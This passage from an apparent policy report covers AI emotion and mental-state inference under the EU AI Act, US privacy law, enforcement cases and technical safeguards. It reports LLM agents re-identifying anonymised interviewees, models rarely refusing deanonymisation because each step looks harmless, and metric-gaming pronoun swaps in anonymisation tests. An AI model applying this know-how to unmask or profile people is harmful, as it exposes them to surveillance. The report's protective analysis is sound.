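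The ban on crime prediction covers AI that assesses someone's risk of committing an offence solely from profiling or personality traits. It doesn't cover software that helps a human assess objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police could use software to analyse evidence that a man had planned a robbery, but not to rate him as a likely robber because he is impulsive and resembles past offenders. A chatbot company that reports a user's detailed plan to kill someone is probably outside the ban too, because it acts on what the user wrote rather than on the kind of person he seems to be.

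### Emotions in written text

The European Commission reads the workplace ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data obtained by technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The text of the ban does not specify a kind of data, but the Act separately defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the Commission applies the same limit to the ban. On this reading, the ban does not cover an employer who scans the text of staff emails for signs of anger, but it does cover one who infers anger from keystrokes, or the way staff type.

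The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission's reading is probably more likely to prevail, because the Act's preamble refers to biometric data when it explains the ban. But employees could argue that the legislators left the word "biometric" out of the ban itself and that an email can reveal as much as a voice.

The definition excludes beliefs and personality traits, whatever data they are inferred from. Intentions are less certain, because the definition includes them but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission's guidelines treat the two together, which suggests that an employer may not use a worker's voice to infer that she plans to resign, though a court that followed the ban's exact wording might disagree.

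### The duty to inform and the high-risk rules

Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban is subject to two other sets of rules. Under one, which has applied since 2 August 2026, whoever uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission (2026) explains in its final guidelines that people, including children, must be told no later than their first exposure. For example, a computer game could show players a pop-up before it starts, telling them that it will record their faces to capture their emotions.

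The Act does not require the notice to say why the system is being used, although data protection law may. The Act requires no notice when the system is lawfully used to detect, prevent or investigate crime. Giving notice does not make an illegal use legal.

The Act also classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, so providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, and design for accuracy and human oversight. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments did not delay the duty to inform people about emotion recognition, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out.

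A system already on the market before December 2027 has to meet the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the law firm Cooley, a company can keep selling new copies of the same model. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to release products before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. AI lie detectors for border officials, like the one in the iBorderCtrl project, are classed as high-risk rather than banned.

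The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples of high-risk emotion recognition, including police body cameras that flag "aggressive posture" and a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the result. The table shows how the rules on emotions differ by setting and type of data if the Commission's reading is right.

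| What the software analyses | Workers, applicants and students | Customers and other users |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, face, posture or typing rhythm | Banned since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons | Notice required since August 2026; high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| Words alone | Outside the ban; high-risk rules from December 2027 if used to select or evaluate people | No specific rules on emotion; the GDPR and the manipulation bans still apply |

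### A call-centre voice monitor

Suppose a call centre in Lyon uses software to detect anger in both voices on every call. The AI Act allows the company to do this to customers if it tells them, and the high-risk rules will also apply from December 2027. The Act bans doing it to employees, so the software would have to ignore the employee's voice. The Commission allows an exception for an employee's personal training if human resources staff never see the results and the results can't affect the employee's job.

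The company might instead transcribe the call and estimate the employee's mood from her words alone. It could then argue that the ban no longer applies, although her manager would get much the same report. The GDPR would still require a legal ground and a proper explanation to the employee, and the high-risk rules for monitoring workers would apply from December 2027. But neither set of rules would forbid the practice outright.

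### A chatbot that infers sadness from typing

On the European Commission's reading, a chatbot that infers sadness from the words a woman types isn't an emotion recognition system, so the AI Act doesn't require the company to warn her about the inference. If the chatbot instead uses the rhythm of her keystrokes, the company has to notify her, and the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027. The Commission's draft guidelines say that language-based AI companions aren't specifically classified as high-risk, although companions that analyse voice or video might be.

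So the company has to warn her about software that infers her mood from pauses, but not about software that interprets "I can't stop crying". This makes some sense, because she knows what she wrote but may not know that her pauses reveal anything. However, the woman with the sick-leave note didn't know that her words revealed pressure at work either. The law would fit this reasoning better if it distinguished what people state from what software infers, instead of text from biometric data.

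The GDPR fills part of the gap. A profile that suggests depression is sensitive data, unlike a passing sadness, so the chatbot company would need explicit consent or another exception to create one. If the company used the woman's sadness to sell her something harmful, it might also break the ban on manipulation. Since the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office has been responsible for supervising chatbots whose makers also developed the underlying model. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines.

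### A covert personality score in hiring

If an employer secretly scores applicants' conscientiousness from their written answers, the ban on inferring emotions doesn't apply, because conscientiousness is a trait. The ban wouldn't cover a score based on a video of the applicant's face either, unless the software inferred emotions as a step in producing the score.

The AI Act also forbids "social scoring", in which a score based on people's social behaviour or personality over time leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context. An employer that rejected an applicant because of a score based on years of her Facebook posts could well be breaking this ban. The ban would be harder to invoke if the score were based on her answers in the job application, because those come from the same context as the hiring decision.

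The GDPR requires employers to tell applicants how they use their data, so scoring their personalities in secret is unlawful. It also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning probably covers a personality score that largely determines who gets an interview.

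From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules will cover software for selecting applicants, and applicants will have to be told when it is used. Providers can claim an exemption for some minor tasks, but not if the system profiles people, which includes scoring their personality. But the rules might never apply to software that was already on sale before that date and is never significantly changed.

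### American privacy and employment law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. According to Tech Policy Press, recent federal proposals would cover inferred data but still treat harm as coming from identifiable pieces of information, not from a model's ability to generate inferences.

Some states go further. California's privacy law, for example, treats inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see these inferences even if the company generated them itself. A Californian could therefore ask whether a chatbot company has listed her as anxious. Since 2023, employees have been able to ask their employers similar questions. From January 2027, new rules will require employers to notify people before letting an automated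 system make a hiring decision.

Washington State's health privacy law comes closest to solving the problem of companies inferring health information from unrelated data, such as lotion purchases. It covers information inferred this way and lets people sue, but it doesn't protect people in their role as employees.

Opt-out and deletion rights help only people who use them. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* discusses the argument that these rights fail because of how data brokers' systems work, not because people use them badly. Deleting information gives someone little protection if a company can reconstruct or predict it.

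Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's facial geometry, and people can sue for violations. But once they have signed, the law doesn't specifically restrict what the company infers about their feelings. Another Illinois law requires employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews and get the applicant's consent beforehand, but an applicant who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

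Laws on workplace monitoring mostly require notice. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes a patchwork of workplace privacy laws in 28 states. Maine's 2026 law requires employers to tell staff that they are monitored and why, and to disclose the monitoring during job interviews. New York requires advance notice of electronic monitoring.

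Gelman and colleagues also explain that employers want psychological information because staff who steal data or sabotage systems may show resentment or financial strain beforehand. They recommend tuning security tools to relevant psychological and behavioural signs. American employers can mostly do this if they give notice. Employers in the EU could not use this reason to justify biometric emotion recognition, because the safety exception doesn't cover protecting property.

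### Lie detectors and brain data

Some older American laws restrict some inferences more directly. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Massachusetts bans them in employment and defines them broadly enough to include written tests that purport to assess honesty.

Brendan Baker, who had applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS, sued the company under the Massachusetts law in 2023. He had recorded a video interview on HireVue's platform, answering questions such as what integrity meant to him. He alleged that AI had analysed his expressions and voice to help judge his honesty, and that CVS had not given applicants the notice about lie detectors that the law requires. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided whether the software was a lie detector.

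The case shows the advantage of a law that defines a technology by its purpose. Massachusetts legislators didn't foresee AI interviews, but their definition could apply to them, whether the software analysed faces, voices or words. The disadvantage is that a vendor can avoid the word "honesty" and sell a score for "reliability" instead.

The newest state laws instead protect a type of data. Colorado and California added neural data, such as measurements of brain activity, to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana's protections took effect in October 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026. Colorado's law covers such data only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify someone. California's excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. A headband that detects anxiety from brain signals therefore produces neural data in California, but software that reaches the same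 conclusion from someone's messages doesn't. This gap is large because far more people write messages than wear such devices.

### Enforcement

In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, for analysing the emotions of people who called its customer service line. The software searched recordings for keywords and signs of emotion, then ranked the calls to help staff decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back. The bank's own assessment had identified this processing as high-risk, but its notice didn't properly explain it. The bank argued that it had a legitimate interest in improving its service and keeping customers, but the authority found that it had not properly weighed that interest against people's rights or given them a real chance to object.

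This fine came three years before the AI Act's first bans took effect, so regulators can use the GDPR against emotion recognition even without a specific ban. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes, a system outside the Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR. But the Act allows higher fines for banned practices, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

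Regulators can act only on what they discover. Gelman and colleagues describe how the clothing chain H&M kept records on the health and family problems of staff in Nuremberg. This became known because the records were accidentally exposed on a network drive, and a German regulator fined the company €35.3 million in 2020. Managers had gathered the information without AI. A model that infers such information from existing emails would leave even fewer signs for employees to notice.

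In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat some inferences as unfair business practices. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling sensitive inferences about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views, drawn from their phones' locations. The resulting order restricted the use of sensitive location data. The case suggests that American regulators can act against inferences without a new law, though they must do so company by company.

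### Should the law ban emotion inference altogether?

In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on using AI to infer emotions, with exceptions such as certain health uses. One argument for this is that a clear ban is easier to enforce than a duty to use the technology responsibly. For example, a regulator who found a mood score in a personnel file wouldn't have to decide whether the company had weighed everyone's interests correctly. A ban would also protect people who can't realistically refuse, including some customers, such as those calling the only bank that will lend to them.

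One argument against a full ban is that some people want software to infer emotions. The autistic children who used smart glasses at home benefited somewhat, and the participant with obsessive-compulsive disorder hoped for early warning of a relapse. A ban could make exceptions for health and accessibility, but each exception would need a definition, and vendors would try to fit their products into it. Vendors could also try to evade the ban by renaming "anger" as "tone" or "boredom" as "engagement". The Commission has tried to prevent this by treating an "angry attitude" as an emotion.

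Text poses a more basic problem, because no legislature could sensibly require a language model to understand a message but ignore the feelings in it. A chatbot that responds gently to someone whose father has just died has inferred that she is probably grieving. Banning such inferences would ban much of what makes a reply appropriate, including noticing that a user may be suicidal.

This is a good reason not to ban inferring emotions from text in general, but a much weaker reason to let employers do it. A law could forbid giving an employer or school a score for an identifiable person's emotions, whether it came from her voice or her emails, and still allow a chatbot to respond to her sadness. The employer would lose a possible way to detect burnout early, but the European Commission already rules that out for biometric data. The AI Act lets EU countries adopt rules on employers' use of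 AI that are more favourable to workers, so they wouldn't have to wait for it to be amended.

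## Technical and organisational safeguards

A ban on giving employers mood scores would be easier to enforce if the software couldn't produce them. Engineers and organisations can protect people at four points: before anyone collects data, when a system infers a mental state, when someone stores or shares the result, and when someone acts on it. Most engineering work so far protects a system's input data, which helps against thieves more than against the system's owner.

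*Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 to 2024 that proposed technical ways to protect privacy in emotion recognition. Of these, 39 described the input, such as faces, voices or brain recordings, as sensitive. Only six discussed the sensitivity of the inferred emotions, and only two tried to stop software from inferring emotions at all. About a third equated privacy with data security, and 13 treated privacy as an obstacle to collecting enough data.

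The review mainly covered three large collections of computing papers and may have missed work published elsewhere, but the search alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 39 to six. If a company encrypts every video of its staff and lets only their managers see the resulting stress scores, it has solved the problem that most of these papers address. However, the managers can still see the scores, which are probably what staff most wanted to keep private.

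### Collecting less

The surest way to prevent an AI system from inferring someone's mental state is to withhold the information it would use. The woman with the sick-leave note could have asked the chatbot for a polite template and added the details about her fever and the client handoff herself. Companies can also limit the data they collect, a practice engineers call data minimisation. Chowdhary and colleagues describe one team that estimated drivers' emotions from traffic, weather and the temperature in the car instead of faces and voices, and another that measured the engagement of a whole class instead of individual pupils.

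The classroom system protects pupils better than the car system protects drivers, because it never produces a result about an individual pupil. The car system still estimates how a particular driver feels, and if that estimate is accurate, it reveals as much as one based on the driver's face.

A phone or laptop can also run the model, so that recordings never leave the device. Federated learning extends this to training. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, which a server combines. Of the 33 papers in the review that addressed the risk of exposing input data, 19 used this method. Keeping data on the device limits the damage from a break-in at a central server, but it doesn't restrict what anyone does with the model's inferences. A work laptop could analyse its user's face without sharing the video and still send her manager the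 word "stressed".

### Rewriting text to hide clues

Ordinary anonymisation software deletes names, email addresses and other explicit identifiers, but the remaining text can still identify people. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who writes online that they walked over to see the "left shark thing" live after their final exams. The comment names no place, but the phrase refers to a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

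Staab and colleagues' method uses two LLMs to anonymise text. The first tries to infer attributes of the writer, such as age, sex and location, and explains its guesses. The second uses those explanations to rewrite the passages that revealed the attributes. The process repeats until the first LLM can't infer anything more or a fixed number of rounds is complete. After three rounds, inference accuracy had fallen from 66.3% to 45.3%. This was a better result than commercial tools achieved at the time, but accuracy was still more than two-thirds of its original level.

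People who rewrite text by hand often fail to stop a model from inferring personal attributes. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) asked 240 Americans to guess what a model could infer from short texts, and they did little better than chance. When they were then told which attribute a model could infer and asked to rewrite the text to hide it, their versions blocked the inference only 28% of the time. ChatGPT's versions did better, while those of Rescriber, a tool built to remove personal details, did worse. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy because the clue usually survives rewording. Making details vaguer or more ambiguous worked better. Outside a study, nobody tells people which attribute to hide, so the 28% figure probably overstates how well they can protect themselves.

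Attackers have also improved, because LLMs can now search the web for people who match a text. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 1,250 interviews Anthropic had published about people's work with AI. For 53 of them, a search agent had already found a specific person who appeared to be the interviewee, or a small group that appeared to include them. They rewrote these 53 interviews in several ways and had three newer models try to identify the interviewees again.

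The paper's own method, AURA, uses a web-searching model to find details in an interview that could identify someone, including unusual ones missing from standard lists. It masks those details, writes several sets of replacements and chooses the set that reveals least, breaking ties by how much useful content remains. The table gives the range across the three attacking models. The last column shows the share of links between a speaker's background and opinions that a reader could still recover.

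| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting names and other identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Staab and colleagues' rounds of rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Random word replacement, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

Simply asking an LLM to anonymise interviews left 11 to 18 speakers identifiable. Adding detailed instructions about what to change and what to keep raised the number to between 23 and 33, perhaps because the model kept more. AURA did much better than either approach, but it offers no mathematical guarantee of anonymity, and people could use better models in the future to identify speakers in interviews that have already been published.

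The way researchers score anonymised text can also make a method look safer than it is. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, examined this with a score that measures how much a text helps a model guess a hidden attribute:

leakage = (p − π) / (1 − π), with negative values counted as zero

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the true answer before it processes the text, and p is the probability afterwards. If π is 0.5 and the text lowers p to 0.25, the score is zero, which looks like perfect privacy. The researchers exploited this by swapping "he" with "she" and "wife" with "husband" in medical case descriptions. This swap got the best score of any method tested on those cases. But when they told the model about the swap, the average probability it assigned to the patient's true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77, which shows that the swap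 had misled the model without removing the information.

Such a trick can also leave the writer with a false profile, which may harm her as much as a true one. Test results also depend on the attacking model. Switching models changed the verdict in 124 of 504 comparisons between anonymised texts, usually by making a difference statistically clear or unclear, and in five it reversed which text looked more private. A vendor who advertises anonymous text should therefore name the models that failed to profile the writer from it.

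These studies tested facts such as age, sex and occupation, or a person's identity. Moods and intentions may be harder to hide because they are often part of what the writer wants to convey. In the sick-leave note, the woman's offer to finish the handoff suggests pressure at work, but she can't delete the offer without changing what she tells her manager.

Someone who uses a company's chatbot to remove clues about themselves from their writing reveals the original text to the company. *GRASP* (2026) addresses this by training a small model to find and remove the clues entirely on the user's own device. To rewrite text well, the model has to learn to infer private attributes from it, so someone could also use it on other people's messages without any company seeing.

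### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one person's record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single person's record. M is a procedure that includes some randomness, such as training a model, and S is any set of possible results. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S]

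The two datasets can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. If ε is close to 0, e^ε is close to 1, and each result is almost equally likely with or without the person's record.

Suppose a researcher wants to publish how many of 5,000 volunteers are depressed. The researcher adds random noise to the count, and the probability of the noise falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of 1 away from zero. One person's record can change the true count by at most 1, so it can change the probability of any published number by at most a factor of e^ε, as differential privacy requires. With ε = 0.1, the noise is typically around 10, too little to matter for a count of 1,200.

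Suppose a company uses volunteers' messages to train a model that detects stress, again with ε = 0.1. Without one particular woman's messages, there is a 20% chance that the model will learn to treat short replies at midnight as a sign of stress. With them, the chance is at most 20% × e^0.1, or 22.1%. Anyone who studies the finished model can learn almost nothing about whether she took part.

A month later her employer runs the model on her work messages, and it labels her stressed because she sends short replies at midnight. The differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover this, because it protects the data used to train the model and these messages are new input. The model would label her the same way if she had never volunteered. Differential privacy is designed to preserve general patterns, such as the link between midnight replies and stress, and the employer needs only that pattern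 and her messages. Chowdhary and colleagues raise a similar concern about policing, where data from some people can train systems that invade the privacy of others.

One can instead apply the guarantee to the message itself, by randomly replacing its words before anyone reads it. Li and colleagues tested this too, and the last two rows of the table above show the results. The strongest setting they tried had ε = 10 for each word or part of a word, which allows a ratio of e^10, or about 22,000. In theory, that is a very weak guarantee. In practice, no attacker identified anyone, but the messages also lost all useful content.

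### Models that decline to infer

Even if a company already has someone's data, the model could refuse to draw conclusions from it. Refusals have worked poorly in research on identifying people. None of the three models that Li and colleagues used as attackers refused. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reports that, during development of its agent, models typically rejected only explicit requests to unmask an author. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) is pessimistic about whether AI companies can block such uses, because each task involved looks harmless on its own.

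Blocking inferences about mental states is probably even harder. ChatGPT helped with most of Hussain and Vincent's requests to infer sensitive characteristics, and many legitimate requests look the same. Someone who pastes in a friend's messages and asks whether he seems depressed may want to help him. A manager could ask the same question about an employee, and the model has no reliable way to tell the two requests apart. Chatbots that refused to infer feelings at all would also be useless to people who want comfort.

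People can try to prevent emotion recognition by altering the input. The two papers on preventing emotion inference in Chowdhary and colleagues' review both took this approach, one by adding noise to speech and the other by changing images of faces so that software would miss fleeting expressions. These methods only work for people who control the recording, and an employee can't add noise to footage from her employer's camera. A company could also train a new model on altered recordings to overcome the changes.

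### What AI companies' policies forbid

AI companies also restrict what customers may do with their models. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists practices that customers must avoid because the EU bans them, such as inferring emotions at work or in education. Because the list follows the law, it has the same gaps. For example, it does not cover emotion recognition aimed at shoppers.

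Anthropic forbids the use of AI agents to build profiles of people based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, or to monitor their behaviour without notice or consent. "Personal circumstances" is broad enough to cover a divorce or money trouble, but it is less clear whether it covers a bad mood. In its August 2025 *Usage policy update*, the company said it continued to restrict surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring.

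Anthropic also requires human oversight in high-risk areas such as employment. But according to C# Corner's *Usage Policy Update*, an article on a site for software developers, the 2025 revision clarified that the requirement applies to outputs consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. An applicant may never see the personality score a vendor sells to an employer, so under that wording the requirement might not protect her.

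Companies' promises can be narrower than they sound. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from an archive of company policies, quotes a version of OpenAI's privacy policy recorded in March 2026, in which the company promises not to process sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about a consumer. Read literally, this covers inferences drawn from sensitive data but not sensitive inferences drawn from ordinary data, such as a guess about depression based on questions about recipes and sleep. Most of the papers in Chowdhary and colleagues' review left the same gap.

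An AI company can enforce its usage policies by closing the accounts of customers who break them, but only if it detects the violation. This does not work against an employer that runs an open model on its own computers, because the employer does not need an account.

### Letting people see and correct the user model

A system that draws conclusions about people could at least let them see those conclusions. A list of saved memories isn't enough, because a chatbot can adapt its answers to conclusions about the user that it never writes down. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to read some of these conclusions from inside an open Llama model from 2023.

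As an LLM processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, 5,120 of them in this model. The researchers had LLMs write thousands of conversations with invented users whose age, gender, education and social class they had specified. After each conversation they added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is", or its equivalent for another attribute, and recorded the numbers at the last word. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, for each category:

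probability = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of numbers, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1. The best probes were right at least 94% of the time on held-out conversations.

The researchers changed the model's representation of the user by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the model's activations while it generated its answer. This can affect answers in ways a user would not suspect. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

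The dashboard displayed the four attributes beside the chat and let users correct them. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried it while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the system was right about age, gender and education an average of 78% of the time, a lower rate than in the invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. There were eight men and 11 women, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

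Participants wanted the dashboard, and nearly half used it to find biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day one after he set his social class to low. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also got better answers that way and said it made her sad that the settings that produced them didn't match who she was.

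Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, although one said she would still rather be able to see and adjust it. Correcting an error can also be unpleasant, since a poor user may have to click "low" to get suitable advice. Her correction also gives the company accurate information about her in place of its wrong inference.

The dashboard covered four demographic attributes and no emotions or intentions. A probe detects only the attributes its designers choose, so a user could correct all four and never learn that the model also represented her as lonely. Outsiders can't build such a dashboard for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because they lack access to the models' internal numbers. The tool that Monteiro and colleagues built needs only exported chats, but it can't show what the company's own model has inferred.

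A newer system lets users directly edit its estimates of a person's beliefs and desires. Doering and colleagues trained a model to predict which of 24 places simulated pedestrians were going to. It first estimates what a pedestrian wants and which places they believe are open, then uses these estimates and the path so far to predict the destination. When the researchers replaced the estimated desire with a different one, such as getting food, the total probability of places that fitted the new desire rose by roughly 14 to 34 percentage points. Changing the estimated beliefs to mark the intended destination as closed lowered its probability by only about 2 points.

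Correcting a user model may have little effect if the system also uses current behaviour, because it can make the same inference again from the same evidence. A worker who deletes "disengaged" from her profile may be flagged again the next time she logs off early, unless the correction also changes how the software interprets her log-off times.

### Checks before anyone acts on a score

An organisation should first test such a system on the people it will be used on. A call centre that buys software tested on actors, for example, needs to know whether the software works on its own staff during real calls. It can compare the scores with what staff say they felt. Employees may not admit to being miserable in a study run by their employer, so an outside researcher should collect the answers and keep them from managers.

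The test should also report errors separately for each group, which takes more people than most employers have. Suppose the software finds about 80% of distressed people. To measure that figure for one group to within 5 percentage points, a company needs about 250 distressed members of that group. If one member in ten is distressed, that means testing about 2,500 members. Smaller employers should ask to see a vendor's pooled results before buying.

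Human review helps if the reviewer has evidence that the software didn't use and the authority to overrule it. A manager who sees only the word "disengaged" can't tell whether it is accurate, but asking the worker why she leaves early may reveal a new school timetable. Organisations can check whether review works by counting how often reviewers reject a flag. In the example from the opening section, 60% of the flags were wrong, so if reviewers rejected only 5% of them, most of the flags they approved would be wrong.

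Whoever hears an appeal needs the same authority. D.K.'s supervisors at Intuit reportedly knew why the software had scored her badly and told her that nothing could be done. Appeals against an inferred mental state are also harder to judge. The worker knows best how she feels, but she has a reason to deny being disengaged, and proving that she isn't may mean revealing that a parent is ill. Under a fairer rule, the company would drop the inference whenever she disputes it, unless it has independent evidence about her work.

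Purpose limits stop data collected for one reason from being used for another. A lorry company might install cameras that detect when drivers are falling asleep, then use the records a year later to decide whom to dismiss. A written policy can forbid this, but managers can change the policy. If the camera only sounds an alarm in the cab and stores nothing, there are no records to misuse.

### Three questions before deployment

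Doering and colleagues propose three questions, beyond accuracy, for deciding whether anyone should use a system. Could a prediction harm someone, whether or not it is accurate? Can people seek recourse? Do people generally know that a system might be inferring their mental states? The table applies these questions to two systems based on uses the researchers mention.

| | A robot that infers which object its disabled owner wants | A government system that infers from phone locations who may join a protest |
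|---|---|---|
| Harm if the prediction is right | Little, unless the robot keeps a record of her habits | Protesters may be arrested or intimidated |
| Harm if it is wrong | She gets the wrong cup | The same may happen to someone who works near the meeting place |
| Recourse | She tells the robot to stop | None, because people don't know they are on the list |
| Awareness | She knows, but her visitors may not | None |

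A home robot that infers people's mental states is acceptable if it deletes its inferences after each task and its owner tells visitors about it. Otherwise, it could be used for surveillance, for example if an insurer bought records of how often the owner forgets where things are.

The government could improve two of its answers by announcing the system and letting people appeal. The system would still be unacceptable, because its correct predictions would harm people for exercising a right, and the announcement might keep others at home. The question about harm should therefore matter most.

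The potential to harm people whether it is right or wrong can't automatically rule a system out. Software that looks for signs of suicidal intent has that potential, but it may also save some of those people. Doering and colleagues offer their questions to consider before deployment, not as a complete test. For a suicide detector, the answers depend heavily on who receives the alert. A user who has chosen a friend to be notified knows about the system and can change her mind, while a user whom police visit after an alert may have had no say.
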